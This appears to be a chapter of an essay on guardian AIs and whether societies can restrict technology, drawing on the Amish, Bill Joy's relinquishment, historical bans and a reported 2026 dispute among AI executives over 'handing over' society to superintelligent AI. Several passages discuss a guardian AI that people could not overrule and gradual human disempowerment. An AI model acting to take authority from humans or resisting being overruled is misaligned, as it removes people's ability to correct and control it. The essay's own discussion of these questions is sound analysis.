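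Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) suggests that it may be better to improve the world's rules than to give it a deity who answers prayers. People can learn a rule and plan around it, as they do with gravity. If nobody could catch malaria any more, a family could move to a swamp and start farming. If a guardian instead cured people who asked, the family would depend on its judgement each time someone fell ill. On this view, a guardian should enforce a few stable rules, such as a ban on rival AIs, and otherwise stay in the background.

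Bostrom considers the most extreme case in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about a world where technology has solved every practical problem. Machines have taken all the jobs, and the deeper change is that people have no practical reason to exercise or study either, because some technology gives the same result with less trouble. Bostrom thinks plenty of good things could remain, including pleasure, rich experiences and activities that people enjoy for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as a golfer does when she chooses to get the ball into all eighteen holes with a club, even though a robot could put it there for her. They could keep up their ties to other people and to traditions, for example by keeping a promise made to a grandmother, which a robot could not do for them.

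In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, Zhou (2026) describes a friend who used the AI model Claude to improve a tool-assisted speedrun of the video game Pokémon Blue, in which people use software to work out the fastest possible way to finish. The friend had never run the game, but set a new world record after a couple of days of prompting. Somebody who had spent years on that record might reasonably lose heart. But the hobby does not need a halt to invention, because its members could keep a separate list of records set without AI.

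Someone might still want a guardian to hold back technology so that people have something real to achieve. Suppose the guardian knows how to cure a childhood cancer but says nothing because medical researchers enjoy looking for the cure. Their search would be staged, and children would die to keep it going. If the researchers found out, they would probably feel that they had been playing a game rather than doing science.

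A marathon runner could also reach the finish faster by taxi, but nobody thinks her effort is fake. She knows about the taxi and chose not to take it, and nobody else suffers because she runs. A town could likewise decide to do its own research without the guardian's help, as long as it let sick people ask for the cure. Withholding technology can therefore protect a purpose when the people who want that purpose choose to go without the technology and accept the harm themselves. If a guardian secretly makes that choice for them, the purpose is mostly a pretence.

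Freezing technology would work badly even as a way to keep up the appearance that people are needed. The guardian could still do everything better, so human work would be no more necessary. People would also lose invention, one of the more absorbing things they could have gone on doing.

### Do people want ever more control?

Another argument is that a freeze would contradict what people fundamentally want. People, like other living things, try to gain control over their surroundings. They try to stay alive, gather resources and use them efficiently, and they look for better ways to do all of this. Bostrom and the AI researcher Steven Omohundro listed much the same aims as ones almost any AI would pursue, whatever its final goal. A freeze would forbid the search for better ways and leave people with only today's control over illness, ageing and death. It might also stop them from finding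 out what they want, because people often learn this only after a technology gives them the choice.

Humanity keeps inventing new technologies, but this is weak evidence that people want all of them. Most individuals are cautious, yet humanity as a whole tries nearly every dangerous technology it discovers, partly because each company or country expects a rival to go ahead. If people could vote on these technologies, they might reject some of them. Someone who wants control over her own life also has a good reason to ban a machine that would take it away. If people do seek ever more control, they will probably hate a permanent freeze on technology, but they will also dislike a guardian they cannot overrule, and they might gladly accept a ban on superintelligence.

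### The dispute of November 2026

In late 2026 the leaders of AI companies began to argue in public about whether people should ever hand decisions over to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, had told an audience at Harvard in October that there was a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines would replace humans as the driving force of society. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people held this view because they thought the change was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. He urged his listeners to reject the consensus. On 18 November he published a version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), as his own view rather than OpenAI's.

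Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, describes a "handover" in which humanity survives but lets an AI direct its future. She quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would ask a godlike AI that people had judged to be fully aligned to "please arrange the world as you see fit". Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean in such a world, or when most of humanity would have consented to it.

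Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in November that a cure for cancer was "a terrible sales pitch" if it meant losing all control over the future. Later that month, on 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Neither named Anthropic. Three days after Wang's post, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems.

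Mills explains their reasoning using driverless cars. Once statistics show that AI drives more safely than people, people should drive much less. Likewise, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person can, refusing to let it take over may be irrational or even unethical. She also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said in February that in life-critical cases "we really want to turn it over" to AI. But he also expected "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. A spokesperson told her that Anthropic trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

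Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Castro reports that he opposes letting AI govern society but often favours letting it complete a task such as designing a cancer drug. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, also reports his complaint that rival executives repeat slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report.

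Commentators disagree about the denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements and thinks the Axios report framed the issue uncharitably. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, says it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are compatible with the denial if he meant handing over only particular tasks, but they do not show how many tasks people could hand over before they lost control of the government too.

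A guardian AI does not fall clearly on either side of Amodei's line. Turning back an invasion looks like a task, but deciding which AIs Brazil may train looks like governing, even if the guardian does nothing else. Pettit's test suggests a better place for the line. People who delegate a job remain in charge if they can judge how well the AI is doing it and take the job back. A city could put human drivers back in its buses as long as some people still knew how to drive, but it could not take back responsibility for its own defense if the guardian resisted.

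Executives Wang, Altman and Amodei all say that humans should stay in control, so their statements are closer to each other than their quarrel suggests. Mowshowitz doubts that any of their companies has a plan for keeping humans in control. Except for not building superintelligence, he considers the alternatives to a handover that he has seen either worse or too unstable to last.

### When nobody can refuse

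An imposed freeze overrides people's choices. Even a well-meaning guardian that forbids a new medicine to keep people safe is deciding for them how much risk they should take.

But leaving technology alone does not guarantee that people can choose how to live. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that decision-makers will face pressure to replace humans with AI throughout society, and that competitors will displace those who resist. A government could try to protect human workers, but the companies that profit from replacing them would have more money each year to spend on changing the law and public opinion. Humans could permanently lose their influence this way without any AI ever seizing power.

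This process can happen without anyone interfering with anyone else, and without a master in Pettit's sense, because no single person or machine has to direct it. Yet it can leave people with fewer choices than a modest ban would have. A patient may keep her legal right to refuse an AI doctor long after the last human doctor in her district has retired. A guardian could protect that right by requiring every district to keep a human doctor, but it would then be overruling the voters who would rather spend the money on something else.

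## What do the Amish show about choosing technology?

For more than a century, the Amish have kept the option of living without cars by refusing them as a group. Because whole communities travel by horse and buggy, some people still build buggies for a living, and friends still live close enough to visit at ten miles an hour.

The Amish are a Christian group with roots in sixteenth-century Europe, and most now live in the rural United States. They still adopt new technology, so they are not an example of a permanent freeze, although many outsiders believe they stopped at some date in the past. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, guesses in The Technium's *Amish Hackers* that they live about fifty years behind everybody else.

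The Amish population is also growing quickly. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) puts it at 421,200 in North America, including children, up 32 per cent since 2017. Hardly any outsiders join, but couples have five or more children on average, and at least 85 per cent of those children join the church as young adults.

### How a church district decides

Each Amish church district, a congregation of 20 to 40 households, makes its own decisions about new inventions. There are 3,285 districts, and no central body makes these decisions for them. Each district has its own Ordnung (German for "order"), a set of rules about dress, worship, business and technology that is rarely written down. Amish America's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?* describes the bishop going through the rules from memory, with help from the deacon and ministers. Members promise to obey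 the Ordnung when they are baptised, and Elizabethtown College notes that they may be excommunicated if they break that promise.

A new device usually enters an Amish community through an enthusiast. In a typical case Kelly describes, a man he calls Ivan asks his bishop for permission to try a gadget. The bishop agrees on condition that Ivan will give it up if it hurts him or others. Ivan's family and neighbours then watch what happens, sometimes for years. Some Amish tried credit cards this way, probably for their businesses at first. A number of farmers ran up debts that their relatives had to help pay, and the elders ruled against the cards.

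According to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*, a district may also wait to see how a technology affects another district before deciding whether to allow it. Every district can watch the rest of America, which has usually used the technology for decades.

Twice a year, about two weeks before communion, members meet in council to review the Ordnung and say whether they agree with it. Elizabethtown College's *Religious Rituals* explains that communion goes ahead only when the congregation is "at peace". A quarrel over telephones can therefore delay the most important service of the season, which gives everyone a reason to settle it and a stubborn minority some bargaining power.

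Accounts differ on how much power the bishop has. According to Kelly, bishops can say no at any time. The historian Steven Nolt writes in *You hold the whole world in your hand* that bishops cannot decide for the church, and that every baptised man and woman has an equal vote. But the bishop manages the agenda, so he can delay approval of a device or choose not to object when people start using it.

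The Amish mainly ask what a device will do to their families and their community. Jameson Wetmore, a researcher at Arizona State University, found this concern behind the ban on owning cars, according to Peaceful Societies' summary of his 2007 article. Buggies look much alike and go at about the same speed, whereas a car lets its owner show off and lets young people drive to town for the evening. Donald Kraybill, perhaps the best-known scholar of the Amish, similarly says in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way* that the ban preserves a "close-knit, face-to-face" community. Wetmore says the Amish also choose technologies that set them apart from their neighbours, so a rule can be useful partly because it looks odd.

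A very new technology can easily pass this test. Kelly met farmers who plant genetically modified corn because insects weaken the stalks of ordinary corn, and someone then has to pitch the broken ones into the thresher by hand. The alternative was an expensive modern harvester. The new corn let families keep their old, paid-off equipment and go on farming together.

### Telephones, air tools and solar panels

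Some Amish households in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, installed telephones in the early 1900s. Nolt recounts that gossip over the lines led to a series of conflicts, and in 1910 the households disconnected their phones. But phones were still useful for calling a doctor or a customer, so families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes. *Technological Prudence* (Miller 2011) describes a farmer in Maryland who shares a landline two minutes' walk from his house with two other families. The walk doesn't stop anyone from calling a vet, but it discourages long chats.

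Mobile phones made this compromise harder to keep. The first Amish users were reportedly two ministers who worked as building contractors, and their bishops let them have the phones if they left them in their drivers' vans. Then phones acquired cameras and the internet. Ems's *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over* describes one settlement's response, the "black-box phone", a landline telephone wired to a box that connects it to the mobile network, with power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. A building crew can take it to work, but it is too bulky for a pocket, it cannot send texts, and everybody in the van can hear the conversation. About a hundred crews left the settlement every day, and its ministers hoped the crews would give up their mobile phones for it.

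Amish churches want businesses close to home, because a man who works for an outside firm spends his days away from his community. Those businesses have to compete with factories. Daily Herald's *New technology is making us more like the Amish* gives this as the reason for allowing belt sanders that run on compressed air. In a workshop that Kelly visited, a diesel engine the size of a dump truck filled a tank with compressed air, and pipes carried the air to saws, drills and planers throughout the building. Mechanics now convert blenders and sewing machines to run on compressed air too, though a minister told Wetmore that nobody had yet found a way to run a television on it.

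The joke also explains why solar panels are harder to judge. Nolt writes that the Amish object to mains power because a socket in every room shows that the family is ready to plug in anything. Solar panels remove the objection to a wire from town, but not this one. People first used them for chores such as pumping water, and Kelly expected them to spread slowly into the house. Elizabethtown College's *Technology* (2013) lists household appliances among the things some Amish now run on solar power. When electricity came only from the grid, a family could keep out the television by refusing one connection, but a family with solar panels has to refuse the television itself.

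In many districts people may use a thing that they may not own, or may use it only in some places.

| Technology | What many districts refuse | What many of them allow |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Owning or driving one | Paying a non-Amish driver for a ride |
| Telephone | A phone in the house | A shared phone in a hut, or one near the workshop |
| Electricity | A connection to the public grid | Batteries, diesel generators and solar panels |
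| Workshop tools | Tools that plug into the mains | The same tools run on compressed air |
| Internet | A connection at home | A public library's computer, or filtered access at work |

Nolt argues that this practice, which outsiders often call hypocrisy, is consistent because the Amish think the main danger of technology is that it makes people independent of each other. A man who has to ask for a lift cannot go wherever he likes, and he owes somebody a favour afterwards. The rules also get looser with distance from home. Schools often have little more than a clock, a stove and a hand pump, while a contractor building houses for outsiders may use tools that his church would forbid in a workshop beside his own house.

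Districts disagree about nearly all of this. Around Shipshewana, Indiana, mobile phones have been fairly common for years. The Swartzentruber Amish of upstate New York will not speak into a telephone at all and ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them. A disagreement can also split a church. *Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) describes a dispute over kerosene refrigerators in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most members wanted them, but some leaders did not. Many churches adopted the refrigerators, one conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to start a stricter community in Michigan.

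The process also depends on people being able to see what their neighbours are doing, and a phone is easier to hide than a car. Ems met many people who owned mobile phones although their churches had a rule against it, and Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* describes an unspoken deal in which ministers preach against phones and computers but seldom stop business owners from using them. Ems thinks this gives members room to adapt tools to their work and their values. It could also eventually end collective decisions. An Amish businessman whom Nolt quotes feared this, telling a group of young people in 2014 that nobody makes consistently good choices alone, and that a phone with the internet hides a person's choices from everyone who could help.

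### A chatbot on a flip phone

Some Amish people have begun to use AI. *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), a New York Magazine article reposted by QOSHE, describes the journalist Erik German's visit to the Wengerd family in Holmes County, Ohio. Daniel Wengerd is a minister whose church has banned smartphones and social media but allows electric bicycles, flip phones, solar power and filtered internet access. He had used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who saw at once that it did not sound like him.

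Most of the use German found was for business. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Maggie Harrison Dupré reports that Ian Wengerd, whose metalworking company employs about 30 people, told German he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. His 19-year-old cousin John likes having the chatbot only at work because it means he can't lie in bed asking it questions. Few of their neighbours have tried generative AI. Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* cites an estimate by Marcus Yoder, of a local Amish and Mennonite heritage centre, that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County are online and fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried it. That is fewer than 2,000 people in a settlement of about 40,000.

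One of these users needed to research an excavating machine for his employer and had no computer at hand. His church bans smartphones, so he called ChatGPT's telephone number from his flip phone. Until then, banning devices had been a fairly effective way to limit what people could do with technology. AI makes such bans less effective because people can now reach a very capable system through a telephone that their church approved years ago. A district that wanted to keep chatbots out would have to forbid talking to them, which would be much harder to check than whether somebody owns a smartphone.

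### Somebody else has to go first

The Amish show that a people can decide together which technologies to adopt, and adopt them slowly, without stopping altogether. In the terms used for guardians, they practise selective restriction, but they apply it to adoption rather than invention. No district tries to stop outsiders from designing new technology.

The Amish invent little of what they use. They are ingenious at adapting machines, and the man described at the start of Nolt's article holds a patent, but the diesel engine, the solar panel and the modified corn all came from outside. Much of the evidence they use in deciding also comes from outside. According to the Daily Herald article, the Amish treat the rest of America as an experiment, watching what happens to a society that adopts a technology. This is sensible for them, but humanity as a whole has no other society to watch. If everybody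 waited fifty years to see how a new medicine affected other people, nobody would take it and its effects would remain unknown.

A human territory with superintelligences living outside it would be closer to the Amish situation. Its residents could see how a device had affected the people who left before deciding whether to allow it, though they would still be relying on others to take the risk of using it first.

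Trying things out also works only for mistakes that people can undo. When credit-card debts hurt some families, the elders banned the cards and relatives helped to pay. Nobody could undo the release of a virus that might kill a billion people. Kelly contrasts the Amish approach with the precautionary principle, under which people should not use a technology until somebody has shown it to be harmless. The Amish let a few enthusiasts go ahead until they "prove harm". That is a good way to decide about technologies like the telephone, but it does not protect people from the inventions that make a guardian seem necessary.

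The Amish also rely on outsiders. They go to ordinary hospitals when they are seriously ill, and they sell milk and furniture to people who drive to the shop. EBSCO's *Amish Culture* lists exemptions from the military draft and from Social Security, the American state pension system. Because the Amish are pacifists, other Americans would have to do the fighting if a foreign army landed in Pennsylvania. The United States is therefore something like a guardian to them. It keeps the peace with weapons they would never use and mostly lets them run their own affairs. It is also a master in Pettit's sense, because it could end this arrangement.

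### Who agreed to this?

In the late 1960s, Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were sixteen. Three Amish fathers, Jonas Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy, kept their children at home after the eighth grade, at fourteen or fifteen, and a court fined each man five dollars. They appealed, and the Supreme Court decided in their favour in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972).

Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the law violated the fathers' freedom of religion. High school would expose the children, at a crucial age, to values that conflicted with their faith, while another year or two of lessons would do little for the state's purposes. The Amish already taught their teenagers to farm and keep house, and had supported themselves for centuries. Burger also made clear that few others could expect the same treatment. A purely philosophical objection to modern life, such as Thoreau's,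 would not qualify. A new community that wanted to raise its children without AI for secular reasons would get little help from this ruling.

Justice William Douglas dissented in part because he thought the Court had considered the wishes of the parents and the state but not those of the children. One of the children, Frieda Yoder, had testified that her own religious beliefs were against going to high school, so Douglas agreed with the decision about her father. The other two had not testified, and he wanted the lower court to hear them. He wrote that a child who wanted to be a pianist or an astronaut might feel differently from her parents, and if they took her out of school she could be "forever barred from entry into the new and amazing world of diversity". The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, and that there was no evidence any of the children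 disagreed with their parents.

The Amish answer to Douglas is that they do not baptise children. Before baptism, many teenagers go through a period of looser supervision called Rumspringa ("running around"), and some of them try cars, alcohol and smartphones. Anyone who then declines to join has broken no vow and can usually keep seeing their family. Someone who leaves after baptism may be shunned, which Ems says can be devastating.

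Chandran Kukathas has argued that a group may live by almost any rules so long as its members are free to leave. Susan Moller Okin replied that leaving has to be a realistic option. The right to leave means little to a girl who grew up expecting to marry young and keep house, and who never had the schooling to do anything else. A boy with a trade might manage, but even he would have to start again among strangers with only eight years of school.

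The 85 per cent retention rate does not show whether young people stay because they like the life or because leaving is too hard. Kelly talked to an eighteen-year-old named David, who had wondered whether to join the church but could not imagine bringing up his future children without restrictions. That sounds like a considered choice, though his father was part of the conversation. David was also carrying a mobile phone in his overalls, and he told Kelly he would get a black Ford with a V8 engine if the bishops ever gave up buggies.

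A guardian that left communities alone would have to take a side in this argument. If it protected only the community's decisions, some children would grow up unable to choose any other way of life. Requiring ten or twelve years of schooling and a visit to the outside world would protect the children's self-determination but somewhat limit their parents'. The second policy seems better to me in principle, but it could destroy a small community that depends on raising its children apart.

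### Amistics

The novelist Neal Stephenson coined the word "Amistics" for the choices a culture makes, as Amish districts do, about which technologies to make part of its life. In *Seveneves* (2015), the word is used by people whose ancestors survived the destruction of nearly all life on Earth five thousand years earlier. They believe that every culture makes such choices, often without noticing.

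In *Why We Need Amistics for AI*, a 2024 essay in The New Atlantis, Brian Boyd argues that Americans let a technology arrive and only afterwards ask experts for an ethics of it. He complains that AI companies claim to speak for all of humanity and many of their critics claim to speak for the oppressed, but neither group can say what a particular family or town should do. He would leave those decisions to communities that share an idea of a good life. He gives the example of a parent who wants to keep a child off smartphones, which is much easier if the child's friends do not have them either. He also suggests that researchers build several AIs, each reasoning from within one moral tradition, such as Orthodox Judaism or classical liberalism.

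Letting communities decide seems right for chatbots in schools, but it does not work for weapons, because a town that refuses armed drones is no safer from a neighbour's. Boyd wants to ban lethal autonomous weapons entirely, and he turns to international law to do it. The same difficulty would arise with a rival superintelligence or an engineered virus. Communities can make their own decisions about a technology only when its effects stay mostly among the people who choose it.

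In Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024), the internet scholar Ethan Zuckerman applies the Amish example to his own profession. He had given Google's NotebookLM an article from his lab on the size of YouTube. It wrote a good summary with accurate footnotes, and when he asked whether snakes are amphibians, it replied that his documents did not cover biology. He had warned students against chatbots because they made things up, but this one mostly did not. He worries that students who rely on it will never learn to read a pile of documents and find unexpected connections, and that he might lose the ability himself. He wonders whether scholars could have an "Amish-inspired conversation" about what they want from such tools.

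Scholars could have the conversation, but it is less clear how they would keep to what they decided. They have no Ordnung and no communion to postpone, and a young historian who reads everything herself has to compete for jobs with others who do not. Governments can enforce bans where a profession cannot, but they have to use inspectors and fines instead of the disapproval of thirty families who know each other. Even the Amish find competition hard to resist. Ian Wengerd's business came to depend on AI without anyone having to persuade his church that it was good for family life.

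### Could the Amish inherit the Earth?

The economist Robin Hanson has forecast that groups like the Amish could outnumber everyone else within a few centuries, much as Assadi's early farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers. Birth rates are falling in most of the world, and Hanson expects the total population to peak and then shrink. With fewer people to invent things and smaller markets to pay for the work, innovation would slow almost to a stop. Meanwhile, insular groups with large families, such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews, would keep growing.

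The Young Center says that the Amish population doubles about every 20 years. At that rate there would be about 430 million Amish in two centuries, and they would pass today's world population of roughly 8 billion in a little under 300 years. The population could keep growing even if many children left. If couples have five children each, it holds roughly steady when only 40 per cent of the children stay, and grows when more do.

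However, three centuries is a long time for a birth rate to stay the same. The Amish population grew by about 2.5 per cent in the latest year. At that rate it would double every 28 years, which would delay the forecast date by more than a century. Farmland is already expensive in the older settlements, and families who move from farming into business may want fewer children. Hanson also allows that AI able to do most human work could arrive first and upset the forecast. On the evidence of 2026 that seems likely, and machines would then keep inventing however many human inventors remained.

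If Hanson were right, technological change could nearly stop even though no guardian had forbidden anything and every district had made its own decisions at its own council. But in making those decisions, the Amish have always relied on a large outside world to make the engines, run the hospitals and try the new devices first. As that world shrank, the Amish would have to train their own surgeons and engineers, which takes far more than eight years of school, or learn to live without them.

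## Can a society give up one technology without giving up the rest?

When an Amish district refuses the telephone, everyone else can still improve it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000) called for the whole world to give up certain technologies and the research behind them. He called this relinquishment, meaning a deliberate decision not to develop or use a technology that is within reach. Joy had co-founded Sun Microsystems and helped put the Unix operating system on the internet, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology.

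Joy worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms and molecules) because all of them might produce things that copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a single engineered germ or microscopic robot can multiply into billions. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large factories, whereas Joy expected knowledge alone to be enough to misuse the newer technologies. He therefore wanted to limit the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge, which restricts invention as well as adoption.

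Joy considered relying on defence and rejected it. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the living world, and Joy replied that it might attack what it was supposed to protect, as immune systems sometimes do. He concluded that developing any such shield would be at least as dangerous as having none. His two examples, Drexler's speculative design and Ronald Reagan's missile defence programme, are weak support for such a broad conclusion, and it is hard to apply to a vaccine or an air filter.

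Joy first became alarmed in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people would become robots or fuse with them. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) agreed with Joy about the dangers but disagreed about how much to give up. He thought renouncing all technology was neither desirable nor feasible. Renouncing a whole field, such as nanotechnology, was hardly better, because thousands of unconnected projects were making things smaller for their own reasons and there was no central effort to stop. A ban would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would have the expertise. It would also mean telling cancer patients that nobody would develop their treatments. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil added that enforcing such a broad ban would require a totalitarian system. The philosopher Max More had made a similar point in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish,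 the Future*, where he called relinquishment a utopian fantasy that coercion would turn into a "frightening dystopia".

Kurzweil supported what he called fine-grained relinquishment. One example was a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build anything able to copy itself in the natural environment. Another was a design in which a tiny machine must fetch the instructions for copying itself from a secure central server, so whoever runs the server can stop the copying. Living cells carry their own instructions, so this safeguard would not work for an ordinary germ.

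Events have favoured Kurzweil on nanotechnology. The self-replicating robots still do not exist, but the fatty nanoparticles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells do, and a ban on the whole field might well have prevented them. Joy can reply that he asked people to give up only what was too dangerous, but it is hard to know in advance what that will be. In excerpts reproduced in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos asked how anyone could judge future inventions when people cannot even agree whether cars have been good for society. This is a fair objection to banning a technology because its harms might outweigh its benefits, but a much weaker one to banning a plague, since nobody needs to weigh a plague's harms against its benefits.

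### Four attempts

Joy and Kurzweil both predicted what happens when people try to give up a technology, and there is some history to compare their predictions with.

| Technology | What the rules covered | How long | Who enforced them | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guns in Japan | Making guns, and owning or using them without permission | From 1588 or the early 1600s to the 1860s | The central government and local lords | Villagers kept many guns, and the lords rearmed when foreign warships came |
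| Biological weapons | Developing, making and storing them | From 1969 in the United States, and from 1975 by treaty | Each state polices itself | The Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty for years; it remains in force |
| Heritable gene editing | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo | Since the 1990s in parts of Europe, later elsewhere | National courts and medical regulators | One scientist is known to have broken the rules, in China |
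| Mirror bacteria | Building a living mirror-image cell | Since 2024 | Scientists and funders, voluntarily | Nobody has built one, and nobody yet knows how |

The Japanese case is the most famous but the least reliable. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, a Dartmouth English professor, told how the Japanese eagerly took up firearms after 1543, fought huge battles with them, then went back to the sword for more than two centuries. He thought this also proved that an economy without growth could support a prosperous and civilised life. Watt (1979), in *A giant step back*, enjoyed the story but could not see how it proved that.

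Historians of Japan have since rejected much of the story too. According to *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018), the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons in 1588 mostly to stop them from wearing swords, which marked out the warrior class. Officials made little effort to collect guns, and villagers kept shooting the boar and deer that ate their crops. In one large domain, the lord's survey counted 1,630 guns in villagers' hands in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, although Perrin says the Japanese abandoned guns after 1637. In another domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200.

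From 1607 Japan's government allowed gunsmiths to work only under licence, and output eventually fell a long way. But demand had also fallen. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes the historian Conrad Totman, who wrote that guns "went out of style because war ended". A single government had disarmed its rivals and kept most foreigners out, so no lord needed a better gun than his neighbour's. After American warships arrived in 1853, the lords began buying modern rifles, and within fifteen years some of them had overthrown the government.

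Japan's experience therefore showed that people lose interest in improving weapons when somebody else keeps the peace, though not that a society can refuse a weapon it needs. That loss of interest is encouraging for anyone who hopes a guardian AI could make some restrictions unnecessary.

### A broken treaty

Biological weapons were Joy's own example. President Richard Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, and the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, extended the ban to most of the world. Joy explains the American decision as self-interest, because the weapons took enormous effort to create but poorer states and terrorists could then copy them cheaply.

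The Soviet Union signed the treaty and then expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked for Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug developer. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992. The treaty had no inspectors who might have caught the violation, and negotiations to add them collapsed in 2001.

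Kurzweil had predicted that a ban would drive research underground, and in the Soviet case it did, although a superpower hid the research rather than a terrorist group. The violation also shows that narrow bans are harder to check. The treaty allowed work on vaccines, antibiotics and ordinary microbiology, so Biopreparat could hide its weapons program behind that work. A ban on all microbiology would have been easier to check, since any fermentation tank would have been evidence of a violation, but millions of people would have died of treatable infections.

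### Drawing the line at a pregnancy

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year. Other scientists were appalled, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. A survey published in 2020 found that 75 of the 96 countries with a relevant policy prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, some with exceptions, and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering applications to do so.

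Meanwhile, doctors have continued to make genetic edits that patients' children do not inherit. In 2023, British regulators approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease that uses CRISPR, the editing tool He Jiankui used. This is probably the best evidence for Kurzweil's position, because society gave up one use of a technique without a police state and kept nearly all the others.

The prohibition on creating gene-edited babies was unusually easy to maintain, however. A forbidden experiment needs a fertility clinic, a willing mother and a baby, so somebody is likely to notice it. People also gave up little, because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have doctors test their embryos and choose a healthy one. The prohibition may come under more pressure if editing ever offers something that choosing between embryos cannot, such as much greater intelligence. American start-ups were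 already raising money for research in this direction in 2025.

In December 2024, 38 scientists tried to draw a similar line with mirror bacteria, mirror-image organisms that immune systems might not detect. They argued in the journal *Science* that nobody should build them, though some of the scientists had hoped to do so themselves. They did not ask anyone to give up mirror-image molecules, which could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

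The difficult case is a mirror-image ribosome, the machinery that assembles proteins. It would let chemists produce those drugs far more cheaply, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror cell to build. A ban would deprive medicine of this cheaper method, but without one the world would be closer to the organism that everybody wants to avoid. The scientists thought the first mirror cell was at least a decade away, so they have time to argue about this, but they will have to settle it before the drugs become a business.

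### Was anyone really tempted?

In these four cases, people gave up little that they urgently wanted. Japanese lords had nobody to fight. The United States already had nuclear weapons, which act faster and more predictably than germs. Heritable editing has few medical uses that embryo testing does not cover, and a mirror bacterium would be useful mainly for making chemicals. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them around 1990, but by then the war on its borders was ending and the government expected to lose power.

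The research group AI Impacts looked for harder cases. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on Jeffrey Heninger's studies of three technologies that people avoided or slowed down, even though they could have done a great deal of good.

One technology that societies have held back is geoengineering, specifically cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost about a thousandth of that, but climate scientists and campaigners have blocked most experiments. Another is nuclear power. Italy banned it, and American regulation made plants roughly ten times as expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that countries reluctant to use nuclear power lose $1 billion to $10 billion a year, as well as thousands of lives, mostly because other fuels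 pollute the air.

The remaining case is the challenge trial, in which doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them to learn much sooner whether it works. During the covid pandemic, such trials might have made vaccines available more than a month earlier. Ethics boards and medical custom ruled them out until several vaccines had been approved by slower methods, and AI Impacts estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died as a result.

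People went without these real advantages, but it is less clear that anyone who could have taken them was tempted. If Pfizer had run a challenge trial, most of the benefit would have gone to people who did not catch covid, and if a volunteer had died, Pfizer would have taken most of the blame. Regulators face the same imbalance, since the public blames them for approving something harmful and hardly notices when they reject something good. AI Impacts says the best reason to doubt that its cases show much resistance to temptation is that it is unclear who stood to gain. By contrast, a company that expects to earn billions from a more capable AI model has a strong incentive to build it.

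The study also found that limiting the use of a technology tends to slow its invention. Builders normally learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. Nuclear plants were getting cheaper to build in this way until about 1970, when opposition cut the number under construction and engineers lost the chance to learn. With geoengineering the effect is circular, because opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, and nobody can show this without experiments. A society that intends to restrict only the use of a technology might therefore eventually restrict its invention too.

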